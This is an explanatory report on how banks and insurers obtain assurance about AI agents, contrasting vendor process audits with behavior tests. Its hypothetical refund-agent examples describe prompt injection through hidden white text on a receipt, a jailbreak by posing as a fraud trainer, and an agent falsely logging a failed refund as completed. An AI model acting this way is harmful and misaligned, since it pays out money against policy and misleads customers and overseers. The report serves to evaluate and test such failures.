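# Whether Regulated Buyers of AI Check Model Behavior or Only Vendor Processes

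## What an assurance check can examine

Regulated buyers of artificial intelligence are organizations, such as banks, insurers, hospitals, and government agencies, that buy and use AI products under public rules. A bank that uses software to handle customer service is still accountable to its supervisors for what happens to customers' money, and a hospital is still accountable for its patients. So before relying on a product, these buyers collect assurance, meaning evidence that the product or the company selling it meets stated requirements.

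Buyers can rarely gather all of that evidence themselves. They cannot see the vendor's servers or personnel files, and a vendor with several hundred customers will not let each of them inspect its offices. Buyers usually rely instead on an attestation, a signed statement by the vendor or an auditor that certain controls are in place or certain facts are true. One auditor examines the vendor, and every customer reads the result. How much this helps a buyer of AI depends on what the auditor examined, and the best-known audit reports cover the vendor's organization far more than the model's behavior.

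Suppose a bank wants an AI agent for customer service, meaning a system that can take actions, such as calling software tools, as well as produce text. A software vendor builds the agent on a commercial language model rented from a third company, the model's developer. When a customer writes in about a duplicate card charge, the agent looks up the account, checks the case against the bank's refund policy and, if the policy allows it, refunds the charge without employee involvement.

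### Process checks and behavior tests

A process check examines an organization's policies, security controls, data handling and records. For the refund agent, an auditor might pick twenty-five employees who left the vendor last year and look up the day each lost access to customer chats.

A behavior test checks what the agent does when it runs. The bank connects the agent to a copy of its systems with fake accounts, feeds it a thousand scripted conversations, some honest and some not, and counts the refunds that its policy forbids. The test has a pass mark if the bank decides beforehand how many forbidden refunds it will tolerate.

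A vendor can pass a check of its processes and fail a check of its model's behavior, or the reverse. Its access records may be in order even though its agent pays anyone who claims to be the branch manager. An agent with excellent judgment may also run on a server whose password is widely shared within the company.

Some evidence falls between a check of vendor processes and a check of model behavior. Developers publish model cards, which describe a model's training, intended uses, known risks and test results. The test results concern behavior, but a bank that only reads and files the card has run no tests of its own. The developer also tested the model without the bank's instructions or refund tool.

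### Robustness, deception and misuse resistance

"Behavior" is too broad to test. Three narrower properties matter for the refund agent, and a good score on one is weak evidence about the others.

Robustness is the degree to which a model keeps behaving as intended under unusual or hostile inputs. An unusual input may be innocent, as when a customer pastes in forty transactions and the agent refunds the wrong one. Prompt injection is a hostile example, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads so that it acts against its user or operator. For instance, a customer might upload a receipt with a line of white text on a white background saying that the bank has pre-approved a full refund. A fragile agent issues the refund instead of treating the line as part of the receipt.

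A model deceives when it gives a false picture of what it has done, knows or intends. For example, the payment system might return an error, but the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way and enters "refund completed" in the case log. A tester can catch this by comparing the agent's messages with the payment system's records. Telling deception from a mistake is harder. The tester would want to know whether the agent had received the error message, and whether false reports are more common when an honest one would lower the agent's score.

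Misuse resistance is the degree to which a model refuses to help with harmful acts, even when a user tries a jailbreak, which is a request worded to get help the model is meant to refuse. For example, a fraudster might ask the agent which kinds of dispute the bank pays without investigating and, when it declines, ask again while posing as a trainer preparing a course for the bank's fraud team. Misuse resistance overlaps with robustness because a jailbreak is also a hostile input. The difference is that in the receipt attack the agent does the damage itself by paying, whereas here it gives advice for someone else to use.

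### Five questions for any check

The bank will receive a stack of reports, certificates and questionnaires about this agent. Five questions sort them:

1. What does the check examine? It may be the vendor's organization, the bare model, or the finished agent with the bank's instructions and refund tool attached.
2. Who does the testing? The developer, the vendor, the bank and an outside laboratory have different access and different reasons to hope for a pass.
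3. Which properties does the check cover? A test of accuracy on polite, ordinary refund requests leaves prompt injection, deception and misuse untouched.
4. Can a bad result stop the purchase? Some checks have a pass mark, and others end in a report that the buyer may read and file.
5. Does anybody repeat the check when the model changes? Developers bring out new versions within months, and a new version can behave differently behind an unchanged product name.

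When a bank asks for evidence, vendors most often provide a SOC 2 Type II report, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or, more recently, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

### What the auditor does for a SOC 2 Type II report

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on the controls of a company that runs systems for other companies. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants writes the criteria, which appear in full in its *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). Colby (2023), in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*, notes that a 2022 revision updated the accompanying "points of focus" but did not change the criteria.

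The vendor's management first describes its system. The report may cover one or more of the five categories in the title. The auditor judges whether the vendor has designed its controls suitably to meet its commitments to customers, made in contracts, service agreements or public statements, and to make the system function as those commitments and the relevant laws require. In a Type I report, the auditor gives no opinion on whether the controls worked in practice. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked throughout a specified period, and describes each test and its result.

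Those are tests of controls, though a hurried reader can easily mistake them for tests of the product. The criterion closest to the refund agent's behavior requires the vendor to test and approve changes to software and data before putting them into use. An auditor would typically pick a sample of the year's releases and check that each has a test record and a sign-off. The vendor decides what goes into the test, so a release it tried on a handful of friendly conversations could well satisfy the criterion.

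The availability category does not help either, because its objective "does not, in itself, set a minimum acceptable performance level" and does not cover the functions the system performs. Processing integrity is more promising because it concerns whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorized, and whether a system performs its intended functions free from error and manipulation. If the refund agent's vendor had promised its customers in writing that the agent pays only what the policy allows, and had included this category, the auditor would have to examine the controls behind that promise, which might include actual tests of the agent's behavior. But the vendor decides whether to make such a promise and whether to include the category. The travel company ATPI (2025), for example, has a Type II report on its booking system that covers only security and availability.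 The report does not cover whether the system books what the traveler asked for, because that is a matter of processing integrity.

A SOC 2 report also cannot by itself stop a sale. It gives the bank an opinion and a list of results, including any exceptions, and the bank decides what to do about them.

### What the auditor does for ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001

Both ISO standards are for management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organization uses to pursue an aim. ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security, which ISO defines as preserving the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers developing, providing and using AI responsibly. The Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained* describes the two as similar in structure.

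Auditors certify management systems, including those for AI, under a general rulebook, ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) supplements it for AI management systems. India's accreditation board, NABCB, approves certifiers and has copied both rulebooks clause by clause into the form it uses to check them, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The American accreditor, ANAB, applies the same two rulebooks, according to its *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems*.

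The company first sets the scope of the certificate, which can be a single department, as AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* confirms. It also writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has adopted and its reasons for leaving others out. In stage 1 the auditors read the documents and decide whether the company is ready for stage 2, when they check whether it does what the documents describe. For AI, the supplement describes the aim as confirming that the client "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". The auditors work from samples as they interview staff, observe work and review records. The certifier must verify that any major nonconformity has been corrected before it issues the certificate, but it needs only an acceptable plan for correcting a minor one. Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to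 certify the company. Auditors return in each of the next two years and recertify the company in the third.

A bad audit result can therefore have consequences, but a result is bad only if the company departed from the standard or from its own rules. No step requires the auditor to operate the product, and the product doesn't have to reach any score. The list of methods is open-ended, so an auditor may ask to watch a test run. The auditors should be able to follow one, because the supplement requires each of them to know the basic concepts of AI and to have at least one year of experience related to AI systems, and the team as a whole must have the competence to cover the scope of the audit. An ISO/IEC 27001 audit has even less reason to examine refunds, because the agent can issue them wrongly while every record stays confidential, intact and available.

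ISO/IEC 42001 comes closer to covering model behavior than the other two. India adopted its text unchanged as *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024). One control requires an organization to "define and document verification and validation measures for the AI system" and to specify criteria for their use. The guidance adds that the organization should evaluate the system against its documented criteria, and mentions acceptable error rates as a possible basis. A certified vendor will therefore normally have tested its agent in some way.

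But the vendor sets its own risk criteria and target error rate, and it picks the tests. It may omit the control if it can justify doing so. If the agent misses the target, the guidance is to "reconsider or manage the deficiencies", which includes reconsidering the performance requirements.

The evidence an auditor examines also depends on the objectives the company set for its AI management system, because the supplement has auditors determine whether the company achieved them. A vendor would need records of its refund errors if its objective was "fewer than one wrongful refund in ten thousand", but attendance lists if it was "train all staff in responsible AI".

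ISO/IEC 42001 covers the three properties only thinly. The vendor must assess the consequences of "foreseeable misuse", so it should at least have considered fraud. Under the guidance on operating a system, the vendor should also identify security threats specific to AI. The examples given are data poisoning (corrupting the training data), model stealing and model inversion (reconstructing training data from the model). The list is not exhaustive, but it omits prompt injection, the obvious threat to an agent that reads customers' receipts.

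The certification rules reflect these limits. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must state that it does not authorize the labelling of products, and the general rules bar companies from using a management-system mark in a way that suggests product conformity. Product certification falls under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065, although a management-system certificate can form one part of a product certification scheme. The British certifier BSI (2025) offers a technical assessment of the product as a separate service. ISO is drafting a separate series of guidance on testing AI systems, and AIUC-1, a newer certificate, does include tests. Management-system auditing for AI is also recent. BSI became the first certifier accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by the United Kingdom's accreditation service only in November 2025.

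Suppose the developer replaces the model underneath the refund agent in the spring. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the vendor to redo its risk assessment when significant changes occur, but in practice the vendor judges whether a new model version is significant. The vendor must also tell its certifier about changes that may affect the management system, and the rule's examples are ownership, key staff, sites, scope and major changes to the system and its processes. The certifier could therefore remain unaware of a new model version until the next yearly visit. AIQI Consortium acknowledges that no widely adopted standard fully addresses whether performance stays consistent when a company retrains a model or changes the underlying technology.

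### What process checks are for

A vendor can harm a bank in many ways that have nothing to do with how the model answers, and scripted test conversations would not reveal them, however many were run. For example, the refund agent's transcripts hold names, account numbers and complaints about money, and a former engineer with a working password could copy all of them. A fire in a data center could leave the bank's customers unable to reach the agent.

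The SOC 2 criteria cover who can enter the building and who can log in. For availability, their points of focus include keeping backups at a distance from the main site, checking that those backups are complete and rehearsing the recovery plan. The criteria also call for the vendor to assess risks from its own suppliers, which for the refund agent include the model's developer. Banks asked for this kind of evidence with good reason long before language models, and an AI vendor can lose data or go offline like any other vendor.

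Behavior tests also depend on vendor processes. If a bank tests an agent in March, the result applies to the March version. Unless the vendor controls and records its changes, the bank cannot know whether the same agent is answering its customers in June.

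## Banks: model validation and the exclusion of generative AI

American banks use statistical models to estimate how likely a borrower is to default, or how much a loan portfolio would lose in a recession. Because a bank can lose a great deal of money by relying on a bad model, bank supervisors have long expected people independent of the model's builders to compare its estimates with actual outcomes. A SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate does not require such a direct check. But since April 2026 the federal guidance on this work has excluded generative AI and AI agents, so it does not cover the refund agent, which is both.

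### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out the method in April 2011 in joint guidance on model risk management. Bankers call it SR 11-7, the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted the guidance in 2017. A bank that followed it kept an inventory of its models, generally had each one validated by people who had not built it, and reviewed each one at least once a year.

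SR 11-7 was guidance, which does not bind a bank as a regulation does, but it carried more weight in practice than that status suggests. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. In 2025 the OCC issued a bulletin telling community banks that the guidance did not require them to validate their models every year. Presumably some small banks, or their examiners, had thought it did.

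On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance. The Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC issued the same text to national banks under Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdrew the OCC's examination booklet on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models.

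The new text keeps the core of the method but uses looser language. The 2011 text often used "should" to set out what banks were expected to do, while the new one mostly describes what "sound practice" involves. It also drops the yearly review, and the timing of validation now depends on the model's purpose, how often the model changes and what data the bank has.

### How a bank validates a model

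Model validation determines whether a model performs as expected and where it fails. It generally comes before first use. A bank with an urgent need may start using a model before validating it, but sound practice is then to tell the people relying on the model about its limits, and to restrict its use or monitor it more closely. SR 26-2 divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

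Conceptual soundness concerns the model's design. For a credit scorecard, which uses facts about a borrower to estimate the probability of default, a reviewer would ask which loans the developers used to build it, why they chose its inputs and what their own tests found. If all the loans dated from boom years, the reviewer might object that too few of the borrowers had lost their jobs. When a model has no underlying theory that a reviewer could usefully evaluate, the agencies suggest interpretability measures, which help explain what drives its outputs, or a comparison with other models.

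Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened. Monitoring tracks the model's performance after launch, because the bank's products, customers and markets change. If performance is persistently outside the bank's thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.

The agencies also want "effective challenge" at every stage, from development to monitoring. They mean critical analysis by experts who know enough to find the problems, are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing to get the model changed. Standing is the hardest of these to fake. If the credit department can ignore the validators' report and launch the model anyway, the bank has no effective challenge, however good the report. An examiner can look into this without running any model, by asking when a validator last stopped or delayed a launch. Model validation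 therefore includes a process check too, which is there to ensure that the results of behavior tests affect what the bank does.

### 560 defaults against 400 expected

Suppose a scorecard gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 4% chance of defaulting within a year. The bank should expect 400 defaults, but a year later it counts 560.

Even a perfect scorecard would rarely produce exactly 400, so the validator needs to know how far luck could move the count. If borrowers default independently of one another, the standard error of the count is

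√(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 19.6 defaults.

The gap is 160 defaults, or 160 ÷ 19.6 ≈ 8.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap of more than three standard errors in about one portfolio in 370, and a gap of eight essentially never.

That does not prove that somebody built the scorecard badly, because borrowers do not default independently. A recession or a plant closure hits many of them at once. If the correlation between any two borrowers' defaults is only 0.01, the standard error grows about tenfold:

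√(384 × (1 + 9,999 × 0.01)) ≈ 197 defaults.

The same gap of 160 is then less than one standard error. So the validator has to look at what happened that year as well as at the model. If unemployment jumped and the borrowers with the worst scores still defaulted most, the scorecard probably ranks people well, and the bank may only need to raise all the probabilities. If unemployment was flat and the extra defaults came mostly from people who applied through a new phone app, the bank has probably started lending to people unlike those in the development data. That is a bigger problem, which adjusting everyone's probabilities would not fix.

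In both cases the bank can compare a prediction recorded in advance with a count of what happened, without relying on the developer's opinion of its own scorecard. It also has people with the authority to act on the difference.

However, this tradition covers a narrow range of model behavior. Outcomes analysis mainly measures accuracy. Monitoring also checks one kind of robustness, because it can reveal that a model has stopped working after its set of customers changed. But a scorecard cannot falsely tell a customer that a failed payment went through or teach someone to commit fraud, so its validators had no reason to develop tests for deception or misuse resistance. The agencies warn in SR 26-2 that a sound model can be risky if "misapplied or misused", but they mean misuse by the bank, such as applying a mortgage scorecard to small businesses.

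### Models that a bank buys

Banks buy many of their models from vendors, who may treat the code, data and methodology as trade secrets. The principles in SR 26-2 still apply to these models. The agencies call validation of vendor products an important element of model risk management, whether the bank's own staff or an outside party does it. The bank should understand the model's design, development data and performance as well as it can. It should also do its own monitoring and outcomes analysis, and evaluate any changes made to fit the model to its business.

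Trade secrets matter less here than one might expect, because a bank can test a vendor's scorecard from its inputs and outputs without seeing its code. For example, the bank can run the scorecard on 10,000 of its own old loans and compare the scores with the known outcomes.

Bank model validation does well on the five questions for any check. The bank tests the finished product on its own borrowers, either itself or through someone who does not profit from the sale. A bad result can stop the purchase if the validators have real authority, and monitoring repeats the check while the model is in use. Validation is weakest in the range of properties it tests, which includes little beyond accuracy.

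### Footnote 3

In a footnote to their definition of a model, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies say a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. The principles still apply to other kinds of AI, such as a machine-learned fraud score.

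Even without the footnote, the refund agent arguably fell outside SR 26-2's definition of a "model", which is a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The agent produces sentences and payments. But the 2011 definition also centered on quantitative estimates, and the framework was still applied to language models. According to the opinion article in American Banker, applying it rigidly to them was creating uncertainty about compliance. By excluding generative AI, the footnote settled whether the guidance covers the agent.

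SR 26-2 defines its scope by technology rather than use, so tools that do the same job can be treated differently. Suppose a bank decides which disputed card charges to investigate using either a conventional fraud score or a language model that reads the customer's complaint and answers "investigate" or "pay". The same money is at stake, but only the fraud score falls under the guidance. Similarly, if a language model extracts an income figure from pay stubs and passes it to a scorecard, only the scorecard is in scope. A careful validator would examine the language model anyway, because SR 26-2 includes input quality among the sources of a model's risk.

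The agencies also write that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", meaning findings that examiners give a bank to correct. This provision matters as much as the footnote, and it covers the whole document, including what applies to scorecards. Under another footnote, however, supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from managing model risk poorly. Skipping outcomes analysis on a scorecard is therefore not grounds for criticism by itself. But if the scorecard understates defaults for years and the bank makes bad loans because of it, the examiner may well have a case.

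Neither the scorecard nor the refund agent has an enforceable validation standard, so the legal difference between them is smaller than footnote 3 suggests when read by itself. The practical difference is larger. The April guidance describes good practice for validating the scorecard, and banks have validation departments that grew up over fifteen years around that guidance's predecessor. A head of validation who wants to delay the scorecard's launch can cite the text. To delay the refund agent, that person can cite only one sentence in the guidance, about the bank's own practices.

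In April, the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management, with particular attention to generative and agentic AI. The request would collect comments from banks, vendors and the public, but would not give banks a standard to follow.

### Third-party guidance and examiners' questions

When a bank buys the refund agent, the agencies' separate 2023 guidance on third-party relationships applies. It covers planning, due diligence, the contract, monitoring and termination. During due diligence, a bank examines matters such as the vendor's finances, experience, information security, resilience and subcontractors, and it may consult SOC reports and certifications to outside standards. Nearly all of these are process checks.

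A behavior test is most likely to appear in the contract. A bank can negotiate performance measures and monitor the vendor against them, so it could include a maximum rate of forbidden refunds and a right to test every new version. But the bank has to think of those terms, and a small bank may lack the bargaining power to get them.

On September 11, 2026, the three agencies and the credit union regulator proposed a replacement for the 2023 guidance, which they plan to rescind once the replacement is final. Comments were due by November 16. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, quotes the regulators' aim of moving away from "overly broad, process-driven approaches".

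The firm's account gives little reason to expect that a retreat from process would lead banks to test behavior. It describes greater acceptance of partnerships between banks and financial technology companies, more tailoring to each bank, and a focus on material financial risks and violations of law. A customer service agent's mistakes would have to be large to pose a material financial risk. A bank with $50 billion in assets could lose $200,000 a year to wrongful refunds without any effect on its soundness. The bank would remain liable for what its vendors do when they perform regulated banking activities, which gives it some incentive to test them, but the proposal lets the bank decide how. Supervisors can also examine some vendors directly under the Bank Service Company Act.

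By June 2026, the OCC and the Federal Reserve had made AI a standing topic in routine bank examinations, according to Tolomia (2026) in Quartz, who cited a Reuters story based on three people with knowledge of the matter. Examiners press banks, both in writing and in person, on higher-risk uses such as lending, customer verification and sanctions screening. So far their questions have been mostly fact-finding, and they have not ordered any particular practice.

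An examiner who asks a bank about the refund agent learns what the bank reports, which may be far from what the agent does. The questions could still lead to testing, because a bank that must describe its tests in writing to its supervisors has a reason to run some first. But this depends on examiners following up. If they accept "we rely on the vendor's SOC 2 report" without asking more, other banks will soon learn that this answer is good enough.

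State bank regulators produced an AI playbook for their examiners in September 2026. The same month, Patrick Harker, a former head of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have some of the tools they need to ensure banks' AI operates safely, even though federal guidance had stopped short of rules. These tools are strongest where the bank has already produced evidence. Examiners can read and challenge a validation report, but they seldom have the time or access to test a bank's AI agent by attacking it themselves.

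### The OCC's "Super Intelligence" framework

On November 4, 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a more specific framework for evaluating how banks use AI in ordinary business, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026), Bulletin 2026-54. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "Super Intelligence" for the technologies that federal law had called artificial intelligence, together with their promise and advancing capabilities. Despite its name, the category therefore includes an ordinary fraud filter. The OCC discloses that it prepared the document with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

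The framework is the nearest thing to a federal supervisory text on the refund agent. Its list of uses includes customer service and payments, and the OCC notes that it applies more to generative and agentic systems because Bulletin 2026-13 already covers other systems. Its sixteen components include model risk, vendor risk, testing, performance monitoring and cybersecurity.

The OCC's main principle in November was that controls could become stricter as the consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. A bank may classify its uses of AI by those consequences, by how much authority it gives the system and by how closely people supervise it, rather than by technical sophistication. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps employees with drafts. This approach is more sensible than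 footnote 3. Whether the April guidance applied depended on the type of technology, and simple rules-based software was excluded too. Under the November principle, the refund agent deserves attention because it can pay people.

According to another client note, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), some of the familiar model risk principles "may be instructive" for developing, validating and monitoring these systems. This brings back validation as a suggestion, seven months after the exclusion. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of validation to the consequences of the use, how fast the system changes, its non-determinism (the same input can produce different outputs) and its dependence on outside or continuously updated models.

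"Adapt" could mean more testing or less. When a developer replaces its model every few months, the bank has reason to test more often, but it could also use the pace as an excuse to validate lightly. The examiner will have to judge which the bank has done.

The appropriate range, rigor, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is. The OCC groups testing with vendor risk, documentation and internal audit under "assurance," which it describes as evidence that controls continue to operate effectively. An auditor gives an opinion on much the same thing in a SOC 2 Type II report. Testing under this heading could mean running a thousand scripted conversations with the refund agent, or it could mean keeping a file of signed test records from the vendor.

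The component on performance monitoring comes closer to checking behavior. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. The distinction matters for an agent, because one that handles 99.9% of conversations correctly may still fail every time somebody sends the receipt with white text. Under the cybersecurity component, the range of an agent's permissions and tools may count as part of its attack surface, which is everything an attacker could try to exploit. A bank that took this seriously would ask whether the refund agent needs to be able to pay $5,000 when almost all its refunds are under $100.

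Other components concern how the bank manages the agent. The bank may document the agent's intended and excluded uses, what it may access and when a person must step in. For more consequential uses, the bank may also test whether it can detect a failure and suspend the agent. It may repeat the documentation and risk assessment after a material change, which could include a new model version. As with ISO/IEC 42001, someone inside the bank decides whether a change is material.

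The OCC's group of controls is meant to prevent a broad range of behavior, described as "unauthorized, inappropriate, or unsafe actions". A refund forbidden by the bank's policy is unauthorized. Advice to a fraudster is surely inappropriate, and a false report of a refund probably is too. The phrase can thus cover robustness, misuse resistance and deception, but it includes no method for an examiner to detect failures in these areas and no standard for what level of failure is unacceptable.

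A bank also cannot fail the framework. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC says the document creates no supervisory expectations and that banks are not expected to assess themselves against it. Its suggestions are worded with "may" and "could". Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and they should tailor their work to the size of the bank and the importance of the use.

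The framework will probably influence banks indirectly. Banks want to know what their examiners will ask, and law firms are already advising them. Morrison Foerster tells clients that the framework offers insight into what examiners may consider, including testing and vendor management. A compliance officer can turn that into a list of questions for the vendor within a week, and will largely determine whether the list asks for test results or for policies.

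### How badly the old method fits

It is reasonable to leave language models out of guidance written for scorecards. A scorecard takes a fixed set of inputs, so applicants can lie about their income but cannot use the income field to give the scorecard instructions. A language model accepts anything a person can type, and the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research center at the London School of Economics, points out that this flexibility opens the way to jailbreaks and prompt injection. Finding such weaknesses takes red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system fail. Back-testing on last year's customers would not be enough, because they may not have included anyone who knew how to exploit the weaknesses.

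The agent's outputs are also hard to validate. A bank can check a credit model's predictions after a year by seeing which borrowers defaulted, but somebody has to read the agent's explanation of the refund policy and judge whether it was fair. Conceptual soundness is even harder to assess, because the bank cannot inspect the model's training data or inner workings, and even the developer could not explain them the way a scorecard's builder can explain a scorecard.

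According to the first American Banker article, uncertainty over compliance was slowing thoughtful deployment, and the OCC was right to remove that friction. The Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman has raised a similar doubt about supervision in general, saying it was "necessary to determine whether our framework is appropriate", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Fed Prepares New Playbook to Support Bank AI Adoption*. Her remarks also covered Anthropic's Mythos model, whose ability to find software flaws can help both defenders and attackers.

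The main objection, made in the same American Banker article, is that removing a framework that does not fit creates risk when nothing replaces it. Examiners can still invoke safety and soundness to ask a bank how it tests and monitors generative AI, and who provides effective challenge. Another American Banker opinion article, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must face these risks whether or not regulators discuss them, and that financial institutions are among attackers' favorite targets.

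The objection is the stronger argument, mainly because much of the old method carries over. Suppose the bank tolerates wrongful refunds in 1% of cases, and each month employees re-examine a random sample of 500 refunds that the agent has paid. At that rate, they should find about 5 wrongful refunds, with a standard error of √(500 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 2.2. If they find 14, the result is about four standard errors too high. This is the same calculation as for loans, but it gives the bank an answer within weeks instead of a year. It also works for false "refund completed" entries in the case log.

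The method fails when people are trying to exploit the system. A bank can use last year's defaults to estimate next year's, but a month without a successful prompt injection is weak evidence about the following month, because one person may find a wording that works and post it online. Misuse is even harder to measure, since a fraudster who gets good advice from the agent leaves no wrongful refund in that conversation to count. These problems are reasons to add red-teaming to model validation, but weak reasons to drop the rest of it. Effective challenge in particular does not depend on the technology. A bank can ask of any system whether someone competent and independent has tried to find its faults and could have stopped the launch.

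The agencies also made some allowance for opaque models in SR 26-2. They accept benchmarking where theory is of little help, validation without the vendor's code, and use before validation is complete if the bank adds limits. Each of these would suit the refund agent. The footnote gives only novelty and rapid change as reasons for excluding generative AI, and these could as easily have justified looser guidance as none.

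The argument about delay is harder to assess. It is plausible that some banks delayed using language models because they could not tell what SR 11-7 required. But instead of guessing how an examiner would apply a written method to an agent, as they did in 2025, banks in 2026 have to guess what the examiner will regard as unsafe or unsound, with less text to go on. Large banks with validation departments can manage by continuing much as before, while smaller banks are more likely to accept the vendor's certificates.

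Banks will do some testing even without a rule, since they lose their own money on wrongful refunds. Of the three properties, robustness gives them the strongest incentive to test, because the bank bears the cost of a failure directly. If the agent teaches a fraudster how to talk a different bank into a refund, the other bank takes the loss, and the first has little financial reason to test for this.

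## Insurers: what state examiners ask for

Insurers buy AI to price policies, read medical records and settle claims. In the United States, they answer mainly to state insurance departments. The departments draft common texts through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), and each state decides whether to use them. In 2026, twelve states tried out an NAIC questionnaire on insurers' AI. It covers generative AI and agents by name, unlike the federal guidance on bank models. Examiners use it to collect descriptions and documents, but none of its questions requires them to run a model.

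The questionnaire builds on a model bulletin, a template for state notices to insurers. The commissioners adopted the bulletin in December 2023 after a late dispute over the word "bias" (Hilton, 2023, *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'*). According to Carrier Management (2023), the bulletin is meant to ensure that decisions made or supported by AI are accurate and do not violate laws such as those on unfair trade practices. It also tells insurers which documents a state may request in an examination.

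### The four exhibits

Version 5.0 of the questionnaire, the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, went out for public comment in September 2026. Regulators had called it the AI Systems Evaluation Tool until that summer. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*, they renamed it to reduce confusion about its purpose, because it is not a certification, a rating system or a new law.

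Suppose an auto insurer buys an agent similar to the bank's refund agent. A driver sends photos of a cracked windshield, and the agent checks the policy and pays claims of up to $800 with no employee involved.

**Exhibit A** measures how much AI the insurer uses. The insurer counts its AI systems in thirteen areas, such as underwriting, claims and customer service. It also counts the models that directly affect consumers or have a material financial impact, with a separate column for "Generative/Agentic AI Models". The examiner can also request an inventory that gives each model's use and the insurer's rating of its risk before any controls. The windshield agent would appear in the counts and the inventory. The examiner would learn that it exists, which is necessary for any later check, but not which claims it pays.

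Exhibit B covers governance, and examiners can send it as a set of essay questions or as a checklist. The insurer submits its written AI program and explains who runs it, how the board oversees it and how the company deals with vendors. In the checklist, it gives the document and page where each policy appears. The essay version includes a prompt on testing: "Discuss the testing and verification that has occurred including frequency, scope and methodology." That list omits results, so an insurer could answer fully by writing that it tests the windshield agent every quarter on 500 old claims, without mentioning that the agent got 90 of them wrong.

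Exhibit C comes closest to covering how a model behaves. For each high-risk model, the insurer gives the name and version number, the vendor, the model's limitations and any action regulators have taken over its use. It must also "discuss testing model outputs", explain how it validated the model before launch and how it monitors performance now, and give the "Last date of model testing". A candid insurer would probably include some test results, but the exhibit has no field for a score and no pass mark. The insurer also sets the criteria for "high-risk", so it may decide that an agent with an $800 limit does not qualify.

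**Exhibit D** is a data inventory with 25 rows, including aerial imagery, income, social media and voice analysis. For each type of data, the insurer describes how a model uses it and where it came from. These answers can help an examiner spot possible discrimination, since a ZIP code may stand in for race. The exhibit suits a pricing model whose inputs the insurer chose, but it is a poor fit for the windshield agent. The insurer can list the photos and policy records it supplies to the agent, but probably cannot say what data the developer of the underlying language model used in training.

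Examiners may go further than the exhibits. The supplement adds to the NAIC's existing examination handbooks, and insurers' answers should influence "the nature, timing and extent of any further procedures performed". States can also add their own questions. An examiner who doubts an answer could therefore ask for the test files or a demonstration. Whether examiners do so depends on their skill and time, as it does when bank examiners ask about AI.

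### Accuracy and fairness, but not attack or deception

The supplement's examples of output testing are drift (a decline in performance as conditions change), accuracy, unfair trade practices, unfair discrimination and performance degradation. The list ends in "etc.", so an insurer may report other tests. But prompt injection, jailbreaks and false reports by an AI agent appear nowhere in the four exhibits.

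The definitions explain part of this gap. An "Adverse Consumer Outcome" is a decision that harms a consumer in a way that violates insurance standards. If a claimant hides an instruction in a photo that gets the agent to pay $800 for an undamaged windshield, the insurer loses money but no consumer is harmed. The examiner would be interested in the loss only if it became large enough to count as material. The definition covers deception somewhat better. An agent that tells a driver "your claim has been paid" when the payment failed may well break the rules on claims handling. The checklist includes tracking of consumer complaints, which might reveal the failure after it had affected enough people.

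In August 2026, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency for insurers, told the NAIC working group drafting the supplement what stronger evidence would look like, according to NAIC minutes (2026). For a predictive model, Imsirovic would look for a case in which monitoring led the company to change something, and considered a dashboard that never leads to a change weak evidence. For an agent, Imsirovic wanted more concrete evidence that the company has tested the agent's permissions, logs its actions, and can stop it and return to a safe state. Imsirovic also wanted to know whether companies test again when a vendor updates its model.

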